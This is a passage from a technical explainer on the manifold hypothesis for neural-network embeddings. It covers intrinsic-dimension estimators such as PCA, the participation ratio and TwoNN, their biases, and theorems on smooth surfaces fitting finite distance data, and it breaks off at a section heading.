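# Do neural-network embeddings lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and what can clustering show about it?

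## What the claim says and how it could be false

The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that data with many numbers per item, such as photographs or recorded speech, lie on or near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions. A colour photograph takes millions of numbers to store. Most combinations of those numbers would show only static, and the combinations that show a face fill a thin part of the space of all possible pictures. Many researchers now make the same conjecture about the representations that neural networks compute. If the conjecture is right, it helps to explain why networks can learn from datasets of feasible size. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that the number of examples needed for learning would then grow exponentially with the dimension of the surface rather than that of the larger space around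 it. The conjecture is still debated, partly because people use it to mean several different things.

### Embeddings

An embedding is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a trained network assigns to an input. Each embedding is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the list, and the number of axes is called the ambient dimension. The evidence in this debate comes from three kinds of embedding.

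An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into one vector. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) used encoders of two common designs: ResNet-50, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image, and ViT-B, which outputs 768.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is called a hidden activation. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) examines three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden activations have 4,096 numbers at every layer. The activation at the last token of a prompt carries information about all the text before it.

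The token table, which comes before the first layer, is a fixed list with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) studied the tables of four models. The table of GPT2, an older model, has 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each, and Mistral-7B's has 32,016 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

Brightening a photograph slightly moves its embedding in an image encoder a little, so it makes sense to ask what lies between two image embeddings. A token table, however, has one row per token and defines no embeddings between rows. Robinson and colleagues see no reason in advance to expect the rows to form a manifold.

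### Manifold, dimension and reach

A manifold of dimension *d* is a set that looks like flat *d*-dimensional space close up around every point. Rieck, in *'What is a Manifold?', Redux*, stresses that *d* must be the same at every point. Formally, each point has a neighbourhood that some continuous map with a continuous inverse takes onto flat space. In a smooth manifold, overlapping local coordinate systems must also convert into one another without kinks. Machine-learning papers often use a much weaker definition. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, warn that the field uses the word loosely, with no guarantee of smoothness or even of a constant dimension.

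Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. A straight line in a 1,000-dimensional space has an ambient dimension of 1,000 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number fixes a position along it. Its linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to account for most of the variance, is also 1. Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual tool for measuring linear dimension, finds the straight directions along which the points vary most.

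Data can have a lower intrinsic dimension than linear dimension. Rieck's example is 1,000 points on a circle, each padded with 998 zeros to give it 1,000 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone locates a point, while the linear dimension is 2 because the circle fits in a plane but not on a line. Rotating the circle within the 1,000-dimensional space would replace the zeros with non-zero numbers but change neither dimension. Similarly, a sheet of paper rolled up like a carpet has intrinsic dimension 2 and linear dimension 3.

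The gap can be far wider than that. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, a 2026 paper on curved representations of concepts, describes how curves, loops and sheets can bend through more dimensions than they have themselves. An extreme case is the closed loop with coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t* and so on, up to cos 500*t*, sin 500*t*. A single number, *t*, locates every point on the loop, but the loop's variance is spread equally over all 1,000 directions, so PCA cannot discard any of them.

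Geometers use reach to measure how sharply a set bends, which neither dimension captures. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines reach as the largest distance within which every point off the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A straight line has unlimited reach. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point of the circle. In the rolled sheet, a point midway between two layers has a nearest point on each, so the reach is at most half the gap between layers, however gently the sheet curves. Rolling the sheet tighter shrinks the reach without changing either dimension. A small reach therefore means either a sharp bend or two parts of the manifold that nearly touch.

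### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that embeddings lie on a low-dimensional manifold may mean any of the following:

1. The linear claim: a few straight directions hold most of the variance.
2. The local claim: around each point, a few coordinates are enough to locate its neighbours, though the number may change from place to place.
3. The smooth claim: all the points lie near one smooth manifold, with the same low intrinsic dimension throughout and a reach that is not too small.
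4. The grouping claim: the points fall into separate groups, with little or nothing in between.

The linear claim implies the local claim when a few directions hold all the variance, because points in a flat ten-dimensional space never need more than ten coordinates. When those directions hold only most of the variance, the rest can still spread in every direction around each point, so the local claim can fail. The smooth claim also implies the local one, but the local claim implies neither of the others. The 1,000-direction loop satisfies the local claim but not the linear one. Rieck gives simple shapes that satisfy the local claim but not the smooth one, including two spheres joined at a single point, which look like a flat plane up close everywhere except at the join.

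The grouping claim is independent of the rest. A circle is one-dimensional, the lowest intrinsic dimension a continuous shape can have, but it has no groups because there are no gaps between its points. An algorithm set to find five clusters will still divide it into five arcs with arbitrary boundaries. Conversely, almost any clustering method will perfectly separate two solid balls that are far apart in a 768-dimensional space. But a point inside either ball can move in all 768 directions, so the intrinsic dimension equals the ambient dimension and the balls do not lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The linear claim is still true of the pair, because the balls are so far apart that the direction joining their centres accounts for most of the variance.

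| Shape in 1,000 dimensions | Linear claim | Local claim | Smooth claim | Grouping claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | true | true | true | false |
| Loop through all 1,000 directions | false | true | true | false |
| Two hollow spheres joined at a point | true | true | false | false |
| Circle and a distant hollow sphere | true | true | false | true |
| Two distant solid balls | true | false | false | true |

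*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), an influential review, lists "manifolds" and "natural clustering" as separate assumptions that a learning system might make about the world. The clustering assumption gives each category its own manifold, with regions of low probability between categories. Data can concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold without meeting this further assumption.

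### Several manifolds instead of one

The union-of-manifolds hypothesis combines the local and grouping claims. Brown and colleagues put it forward for images, motivated by MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A 1 is little more than a stroke that can lean or lengthen, whereas an 8 has two loops that can vary separately. A single manifold would give both digits the same number of coordinates, but there is no reason they should need the same number. There is also no obvious path from a 2 to an 8 that passes only through legible digits.

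The union-of-manifolds version of the claim is that the support of the data (roughly, the set of places where data can occur) is a disjoint union of *L* pieces, cl(*M*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ cl(*M*_L). Each *M*_ℓ is a connected manifold with its own dimension *d*_ℓ, and cl(·) adds its boundary points. If all the *d*_ℓ are equal, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis, because several separate manifolds of the same dimension still count as one manifold. A difference in dimension between classes therefore refutes the single-manifold version, but gaps between classes do not.

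Brown and colleagues looked for both features in raw images. To test for gaps, they used image generators that transform random noise through a continuous network. They proved that such a generator, starting from a connected cloud of noise, cannot produce a disconnected set of images. If the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should therefore beat a single generator of the same design given the same total computation. Because the separate generators have more parameters in total, the researchers also trained a set on random splits of the images as a control. The prediction held on MNIST, where splitting by class lowered the error score for generated images from 19.1 to 13.5 and splitting at random raised it to 23.7. Clothing images and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed the same pattern. On photographs of house numbers, the random split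 did at least as well as the split by class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the separate class generators did much worse than the single one, which the researchers attributed to too few images per class.

This is indirect evidence for gaps, because learning to generate one class is easier than learning to generate all of them, even if the classes touch. The evidence for unequal dimensions is more direct, since estimates of intrinsic dimension varied widely between classes in every dataset except the one of house numbers. All of this evidence comes from pixels, so a network's embeddings of the same pictures need to be tested separately.

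### Why the scale has to be stated

Taken literally, the hypothesis is trivially true of a token table. Schulte and Rügamer point out that any finite set of points has dimension zero, and that the same holds for the hidden activations a language model can produce from finite strings of tokens. The interesting claim is that the points look like a sample from some surface. No evidence could count against that claim unless it limits how large the surface can be and how much it can bend. Without such limits, one very long curve can pass through all 50,257 rows of GPT2's table, so a manifold of dimension 1 fits perfectly.

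Fefferman and colleagues ask whether there is a manifold *M* of dimension *d*, with volume at most *V* and reach at least τ, such that the average squared distance from the data to *M* is at most ε. The reach limits how sharply *M* can bend. For given values of *d*, *V*, τ and ε, the hypothesis is false if no such manifold exists. The claim that embeddings lie on a manifold can be false only if it specifies, at least roughly, how much bending and error are allowed.

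Noise makes the apparent dimension of data depend on scale. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, scattered 1,000 points along a sine curve and added a little vertical noise. At distances smaller than the noise, a point's neighbours lie in every direction and the data look two-dimensional. At larger distances, the data look one-dimensional, like the curve. At still larger distances, the bending of a surface can raise the apparent dimension again. The estimate is meaningful only at distances larger than the noise but too small for curvature to matter. The same condition appears in the earlier work reviewed in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025).

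Sometimes there are too few points for any such window to exist. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*, a 2024 paper on measuring curvature from samples, offers a rule of thumb: about 50 points show a noisy circle clearly, so a two-dimensional surface needs about 50², or 2,500, and a three-dimensional one about 125,000. At that rate a ten-dimensional manifold would need roughly 10¹⁷ points, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. Even a one-dimensional manifold can go undetected. A thousand samples spaced evenly along the 1,000-direction loop are all the same distance from one another to within 0.1 per cent, so no method that works from those distances could discover that the samples lie on a smooth curve.

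Points that form a clear shape may not lie on a continuous manifold. Activations for the days of the week form a circle inside language models, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that these activations behave more like seven discrete states than like positions on a continuous ring.

### From data to embeddings, and the inference in question

The hypothesis began as a claim about measurements of the world. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, Silva and Langford, 2000) was written with climate patterns, stellar spectra and gene data in mind. *Algorithms for manifold learning* (Cayton, 2005) calls the dimensionality of many datasets "only artificially high", since a few underlying parameters generate the thousands of recorded features. *Manifold Learning* (Meilă, 2022) gives a standard illustration, a set of 698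 grey images of a face, each 64 × 64 pixels. The ambient dimension is 4,096, but the intrinsic dimension is 2 because the head moves only up and down or left and right. The reason for expecting a manifold in this case is therefore physical.

Researchers later extended the idea from such data to the representations that networks compute from it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) treats neural representations as manifolds and uses their shared geometry to translate between separately trained networks. However, data on a manifold can have embeddings that do not form one. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the layers of most standard networks cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of their input, but the layers can still make a manifold cross itself. For example, a continuous map can turn a circle into a figure of eight, which is not a manifold at the crossing. The dimension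 result does not apply to token tables, because their rows are learned parameters, not images of points on an earlier surface.

Some of the evidence offered for embeddings comes from clustering. Lowe and colleagues found that most clustering methods worked best on the embeddings of pretrained image networks after reduction with UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph in a few dimensions. They called this "consistent with" a low-dimensional, non-linear manifold. A stronger inference is that the embeddings lie on such a manifold because clustering improves after UMAP. Its premise is about groups, but its conclusion is at least the local claim and, on the usual reading, the smooth one.

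## Counting the dimensions of a set of embeddings

The linear claim predicts that the embeddings fill only a small number of straight directions, while the local claim predicts that an embedding can differ from its close neighbours in only a small number of independent ways. Researchers test the linear claim by counting the directions, and the local claim by estimating the number of independent ways from the distances between neighbouring points.

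### Straight directions

PCA finds directions at right angles to one another and ranks them by how much the points vary along each. Each direction has an eigenvalue, λ, which is the variance of the points along it. The simplest measure of linear dimension is the number of top-ranked directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 95 per cent.

The answer can depend heavily on that share. Suppose one direction has a variance of 90 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. One direction is enough for 90 per cent of the variance, but 95 per cent takes 51 directions and 99 per cent takes 91. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

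γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If *D* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ equals *D*. In the lopsided example, γ is about 1.2. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) treats γ as a soft count of directions, because one tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it. The paper cites earlier work in which the γ directions with the most variance typically held 70 to 80 per cent of the total.

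A smaller version of the 1,000-direction loop shows that these measures can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. It has 20 coordinates, cos *k*θ and sin *k*θ for *k* = 1 to 10, with θ running evenly from 0 to 2π, and its intrinsic dimension is 1. Averaged around the loop, the square of each coordinate is ½, and the product of any two different coordinates is 0. PCA therefore finds 20 equal eigenvalues of ½. The participation ratio is (20 × ½)² / (20 × ¼) = 20, and 95 per cent of the variance takes 19 directions. More data would not bring either figure closer to 1, because both are correct measures of the loop's linear dimension.

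Too little data does distort the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues show that when an experimenter records *P* inputs and *Q* neurons, the ordinary estimate follows approximately

1/γ(estimated) ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/γ(true).

The formula assumes that no input or neuron is much larger in magnitude than the rest, and that *P*, *Q* and γ are all large. A representation with a true participation ratio of 50, recorded with 200 inputs and 100 neurons, would have a measured ratio of about 29. The *Q* term matters mainly in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons. In an artificial network the experimenter can read every unit, so the number of inputs limits the estimate.

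Much of the bias comes from the denominator of γ, which amounts to the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs. The ordinary calculation includes each input paired with itself, and those pairs are far more similar than the rest. With 48 inputs, self-pairs make up one pair in 48, which inflates the denominator and lowers the estimate. With a million inputs, their effect is negligible. Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out every product in which an input or a neuron appears twice. A small bias remains, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. In a simulation with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

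They also applied the correction to a Llama 3 language model, using its hidden activations at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far below the corrected one. Both estimates rose towards the middle layers and then fell, so the bias distorted the size of the estimates more than their pattern across layers.

The same limit affects comparisons between datasets of different sizes. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded final-layer activations from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as they answered questions in law, science, mathematics and programming. There were 7,473 mathematics problems but only 164 programming prompts, and 164 points can vary in at most 163 directions. The small sample may explain why programming seemed to occupy the most compact region, with 95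 per cent of the variance in roughly 95 to 115 directions, against as many as 501 for mathematics. The count of 501 also looks like a ceiling in the calculation, because it appears for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one.

### Distances to neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods start from how quickly a set fills the space around a point. On a curve, doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the share of the points inside it. On a sheet it multiplies the share by 4, and on a ten-dimensional manifold by 1,024. The pointwise dimension at *x* is the exponent in this growth as the ball shrinks to nothing:

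*d*(*x*) = lim (*r* → 0) log μ(*B*(*x*, *r*)) / log *r*

Here μ(*B*(*x*, *r*)) is the probability that a random point falls within distance *r* of *x*. On the 20-coordinate loop, two points separated by a small angle Δ are about 19.6Δ apart. The share of points within a small distance *r* is therefore proportional to *r*, so the pointwise dimension is 1, as expected for a loop.

A finite sample cannot reach the limit, so estimators use the nearest neighbours in the sample. The most common estimator in studies of neural networks is TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs only the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours.

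TwoNN assumes that the points around a given embedding lie at random, with an even density, on a flat patch of dimension *d*. A ball of radius *r* in that patch has volume ω*r*ᵈ, where ω depends only on *d*. The ball that just reaches the first neighbour has volume *v*₁ = ω*r*₁ᵈ, and the shell between the first and second neighbours has volume *v*₂ = ω(*r*₂ᵈ − *r*₁ᵈ). Under this assumption, both volumes follow the same exponential distribution, like the waiting times between random events, as *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) sets out in an appendix. The chance that *v*₂ is more than *t* times *v*₁ is therefore 1/(1 + *t*).

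The ratio *v*₂/*v*₁ equals (*r*₂/*r*₁)ᵈ − 1, so the unknown density and ω cancel. The chance that *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds a number *m* is therefore *m*⁻ᵈ, so ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) has a mean of 1/*d*. To estimate *d*, one averages ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) over all the points and takes the reciprocal.

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. The logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, with an average of 0.0846, so the estimate is 1/0.0846, or about 11.8. Ratios near 1 indicate a high dimension because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the second neighbour is usually only a little farther away than the first. Without the ratio of 1.20 the estimate would be 16.6, so five points are too few for a reliable estimate. The random error is roughly one over the square root of the number of points, or about 1 per cent with 10,000.

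*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a common variant. It sorts the ratios, finds, for each ratio, the fraction *F* of points whose ratio is no larger, and plots −log(1 − *F*) against the logarithm of the ratio. If the assumptions hold, the plot is a straight line through the origin with slope *d*.

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses more neighbours. For a point *x* whose *i*-th neighbour is at distance *T*ᵢ, it is

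*d*(*x*) = [ (1/(*k* − 1)) × Σ log(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ) ]⁻¹, summing over *i* = 1 to *k* − 1.

With *k* = 2, the only ratio left is the one TwoNN uses. Using more neighbours makes the estimate at each point steadier, but requires the density to be even and the patch to be flat over a larger region.

Gride, a 2022 generalisation of TwoNN, compares a point's distances to two non-consecutive neighbours, such as its second and fourth nearest or its thirty-second and sixty-fourth. Distances to farther neighbours are less sensitive to noise. Researchers can also run Gride with increasingly distant neighbours to see whether the estimated dimension depends on scale.

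### What researchers have measured

In 2019 Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to convolutional networks, an older design of image classifier. They used sets of 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimated dimension rose through the early layers and then fell towards the output. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimates at the output ranged from 13 to 24 and correlated with the classifiers' accuracy.

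Valeriani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in transformers. They applied TwoNN to one averaged activation vector per input. In ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, the estimated dimension of 25,299 proteins peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 for the small, medium and large versions. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers and climbed again near the output, although the ambient dimension ranged from 480 to 2,560. In iGPT, which generates images pixel by pixel, the estimate for 90,000 ImageNet photographs peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell to a minimum of about 22.

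Near the low points in dimension, an activation's nearest neighbours were most likely to share its image category or, for proteins, its evolutionary family. The researchers could therefore use the dimension estimates to choose the most informative layer without labels.

Recent estimates are also small. *Twins* (2026) used TwoNN on the image features of SigLIP, an image encoder, and obtained about 15 dimensions out of 768. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension for six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters at 1 to 3 per cent of the ambient dimension. For GPT2's 768 coordinates, that would be about 8 to 23 dimensions.

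Anderson's estimate is the most relevant to current language models. It puts the dimension of reasoning trajectories, the sequences of activations a model passes through as it writes out its reasoning, at 20 to 25, or 15 to 25 in the detailed results, for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. The ambient dimension was 4,096 for the smaller model and 8,192 for the larger one. By default, however, the estimate uses only the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. It therefore describes where trajectories start and gives little information about the paths they take. Anderson used maximum likelihood with ten neighbours, on random subsamples of datasets with between 164 and 7,473 prompts.

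### Errors in both directions

These estimates can be far too low. Schulte and Rügamer applied TwoNN and maximum likelihood to 5,000 points drawn at random from solid balls of known dimension, repeating this 20 times for each dimension. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the gap grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger ambient space made little difference to the estimates, so the true dimension was causing the error.

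If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the region around the centre expected to contain one of them has a radius of about 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten, 0.84 in fifty and 0.92 in a hundred. In fifty dimensions, the centre's nearest neighbour is thus most of the way to the edge, too far to be local in any useful sense. Most points in such a ball also lie near its surface, where much of the surrounding space is empty. Both facts violate the assumption of an even density on a flat patch.

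Noise, by contrast, raises the estimates. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested TwoNN on spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions before using it on a trained network. Each test had 500 points in a 32-dimensional space, with added noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension in every test, by a factor of 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for the one-dimensional sphere. Adly drew no conclusions from the dimension estimates for the network.

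Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, curvature and the high ambient dimension, but noise seems to be a more direct cause. If the circle has a radius of 1, its 500 points are about 0.013 apart along the curve. If the noise level of 0.05 is the standard deviation in each coordinate, noise alone separates two points by about 0.4, some thirty times as much. The differences between a point and its neighbours are then almost entirely noise, spread over 32 directions. The participation ratio of the same noisy circle would be about 2.3, because the noise adds little to the total variance, but the ratio could never fall to the correct value of 1.

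Chun and colleagues reproduced this effect on a curved artificial dataset with a known local dimension, where noise made TwoNN's estimate much too high. Their correction can also estimate local dimension by giving weight only to points inside a small ball, and it recovered the true value as they shrank the ball. It needs two recordings of the same inputs to remove the noise, so it suits brain data better than an artificial network that returns the same activation every time.

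Differences in overall magnitude between points are another cause of error. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, studied DANCo, an estimator that also uses the angles between a point's neighbours. DANCo simulates balls of every candidate dimension and selects the dimension whose distances and angles best match the data. On 24 noise-free artificial manifolds, its mean error was 6.3 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for TwoNN and 18.8 per cent for maximum likelihood. When the researchers multiplied each point in a 70-dimensional random cloud by its own random factor, with a spread similar to that found in photographs, DANCo's estimate fell from about 72 to 22.8.

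DANCo went wrong because the varying magnitudes changed the average angle between neighbours. When Huang and colleagues set it to ignore the average angle and match only the spread of angles, the estimate returned to 66.7. They also compared the two versions on four convolutional networks, using sets of 500 ImageNet photographs. At the layer where the dimension peaked, the version that matched the average angle gave 17 to 37, while the version that ignored it gave 115 to 248 from the same activations.

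The angles indicate whether the neighbours are close enough for any of these methods to work. Within a small flat patch, the angle between the directions to two neighbours averages 90 degrees, whatever the dimension. Huang and colleagues show that when the points are too sparse for their dimension, the angle approaches 60 degrees, as in an equilateral triangle, and unequal magnitudes can push it lower. At the peak layers they measured 46 to 53 degrees, and no layer's typical angle was above about 63, so with 500 images the nearest neighbours were too far away to be local.

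An estimate of about 20 is therefore hard to interpret. It may come from a 20-dimensional surface, a simple curve with noise, or a cloud of 70 or more dimensions sampled at too few points. Anderson's and Mabrok's estimates are good evidence that neighbouring activations are far from filling their ambient space evenly at the distances sampled, but weak evidence for any particular dimension.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

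Schulte and Rügamer use their theorem on intrinsic dimension to reject a common defence of the estimators, that a biased measure can still show change. According to this defence, if every estimate is too low by a similar proportion, a rise from one layer to the next still means that the dimension rose. The theorem relies on the fact that nearly every layer of a standard network is a Lipschitz map, which means that for some constant *L*, two outputs are never more than *L* times as far apart as their inputs.

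A Lipschitz layer *f* with constant *L* sends every point within ρ of an input *x* to within *L*ρ of the output *f*(*x*). The ball of radius *L*ρ around *f*(*x*) therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around *x*. The pointwise dimension measures how fast this probability goes to zero as the ball shrinks. The constant *L* does not affect the limit, because it only adds log *L* to log ρ, whose magnitude grows without limit as ρ shrinks. The pointwise dimension of the output is therefore at most that of the input.

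Linear layers, convolutions, pooling, normalisation and the usual activation functions all satisfy the condition. Transformer attention satisfies it only if its inputs stay within a bounded region, which is a mild requirement in practice. Operations whose output can jump, such as rounding to a few values or sending an input to one of several sub-networks, do not satisfy it. The theorem also covers a union of manifolds, because it applies to each manifold separately.

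Schulte and Rügamer recorded last-token activations for 10,000 passages of Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and estimated their dimension with Gride at six neighbour orders. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, although the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. They also rose in convolutional networks, even within a single ImageNet category. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, even for comparisons between layers.

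The contradiction is clearest for images, which plausibly vary continuously. Text is discrete, so the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer, and any positive estimate would be wrong whether or not it rose from layer to layer. Researchers who report a dimension of 20 for these activations don't mean the limit at infinitely small distances, and the dispute is about what else the number might mean.

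### What moves the estimates

The distance-based estimators all depend on ratios of distances, so Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances themselves. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as the distances to the thirty-second and sixty-fourth. Adding a similar amount to every distance pushes the ratios towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the ratio is 1.10, which gives an estimated dimension of about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to about 20.5.

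They then considered why the points spread out in this way:

- Ambient dimension cannot be the reason in the language models, since it is 4,096 at every layer.
- The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two activations point in the same direction, hardly changed between layers. It was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.
- The length of the activation vectors grew through the layers in close step with the neighbour distances.

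The growing length of the vectors cannot be the whole explanation. Doubling every activation doubles all the distances and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. In the convolutional networks, the vectors also tended to get shorter through the layers, yet the dimension estimates still rose and fell.

The dimension estimates matched entropy better. Entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions, so it is high when many directions have similar variance and low when a few dominate. It equals −Σ *p* log *p*, where each *p* is one eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the dimension estimates did, in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates largely reflect this spread of variance. The participation ratio also measures this spread,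 and Chun and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they applied it to Llama 3.

Hadfield gives a mathematical reason to expect the connection. He considers a Gaussian cloud, a structureless bell-shaped scatter of points, with a different variance *w* in each direction. The squared distance between two of its points is a sum of squared random numbers weighted by these variances, and it behaves roughly like a sum of fewer, equally weighted terms. Matching the mean and variance of the two sums gives the number of equal terms as (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which is the participation ratio. A cloud with some variance in all 768 directions has a true dimension of 768, but if most of the variance lies in a few directions, its neighbour distances can resemble those of a cloud with far fewer dimensions.

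This weakens the case that a low TwoNN estimate reveals a curved surface. A useful control would be a Gaussian cloud with the same eigenvalues and number of points as the embeddings. If TwoNN gave the same estimate for both, it would add nothing to the PCA result. A much lower estimate for the embeddings would be evidence of curvature or tight groups, because the control has neither.

### Dimension at a stated distance

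The theorem and the rising estimates can both be right. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a flat, two-dimensional strip of length 1 and width 0.00001. The gaps between successive points along the strip average 0.001, a hundred times its width, so the distances between neighbours depend almost entirely on position along the strip, and TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 100,000 and leaves the length unchanged, the strip becomes a square, neighbours differ in both directions, and TwoNN gives about 2.

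The layer is linear, so it is Lipschitz, with *L* = 100,000. The true dimension is 2 before and after the layer, as the theorem requires. The rise in TwoNN's estimate from 1 to 2 still reflects a real change in the data, since the layer has turned a negligible difference between points into an important one. With ten million points instead of 1,000, TwoNN would also detect the width of the original strip and would estimate about 2 in both cases.

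| Shape | True dimension | Directions for 95% of variance | Participation ratio | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop through 20 directions, densely sampled | 1 | 19 | 20 | about 1 |
| Thin strip, 1,000 points | 2 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Strip stretched to a square, 1,000 points | 2 | 2 | 2 | about 2 |

Schulte and Rügamer are therefore right that a rising estimate does not show a rising intrinsic dimension. Their stronger conclusion, that a reliable estimator's output must never rise from layer to layer, holds only if the goal is to estimate the dimension in the limit of zero distance. A measure of how the data spread at the sampled distances can correctly rise. The limit is often less useful than such a measure, because it counts the strip's width of 0.00001 as much as its length of 1, even if the width is only rounding error.

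A dimension measured at a finite distance is worth reporting if readers can judge that distance. To do so, they need the number of points, the neighbour order and the treatment of vector length. The treatment of length can change the result substantially, as when Huang and colleagues raised one DANCo estimate from 24.9 to 72.2 by equalising the contrast of photographs. Estimates at several Gride orders and sample sizes are more useful than a single figure. If they agree over a wide range, they support the claim that a few coordinates locate each point's neighbours at those distances. If they keep rising as the sample grows, the data contain further directions that the smaller samples were too sparse to reveal.

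Even a stable estimate is usually an average over all the points, and an average of 15 could come from 5 dimensions in some places and 40 in others. The smooth-manifold claim requires the same dimension everywhere, so testing it requires estimating the dimension around each point separately, as Robinson and colleagues did for token embedding tables.

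## Testing whether embeddings form a smooth manifold

Even if the estimated dimension were the same around every embedding, the embeddings might not form a smooth manifold. The patches around the points must also join into a surface with no crossings or very sharp bends.

### Any finite set of distances fits some smooth surface

The very long curve that can pass through every row of GPT2's token table distorts distances, since two neighbouring rows may be far apart along it. Requiring the surface to preserve distances is still not enough to make the hypothesis testable, as Liu, Li and Li (2026) proved in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*. Take any finite set of points and any list of distances in which no detour through a third point is shorter than the direct route. For every tolerance ε above zero, some smooth closed surface in three-dimensional space can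 hold all the points so that, if the listed distance between two points is *D*, the distance along the surface is between *D* and (1 + ε)*D*.

Liu and colleagues build the surface like a wire model. They place the points along the curve (*t*, *t*², *t*³), where no four points share a plane, so straight wires between all the pairs never cross. They add ripples to each wire until it is slightly longer than the listed distance, thicken the wires into thin tubes that merge smoothly at the points, and keep only the tubes' outer surface. The shortest route along this surface between two points is roughly as long as the wire joining them. The small extra length compensates for routes that are shorter because they follow the inside of a bend.

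The tolerance cannot be zero. Suppose three points are each at distance 1 from a central point and at distance 2 from one another. On a smooth surface with exactly these distances, the shortest route between any two of the three would run straight through the centre. Any two of the three directions out of the centre would then have to be opposite, which is impossible.

For *n* points, the surface has (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 handles (a sphere has none and a doughnut has one). Four points give 3 handles, and the 50,257 rows of GPT2's token table would give about 1.26 billion. The theorem applies to distances along the surface, not positions in GPT2's 768-dimensional space, but it shows that requiring only smoothness and low dimension does not rule out any finite set of distances. Liu and colleagues conclude that a meaningful hypothesis needs further conditions, such as bounds on volume and reach.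 Requiring a minimum reach excludes their surface, because its reach cannot exceed the tiny radius of its tubes.

### A test with guarantees but no usable numbers

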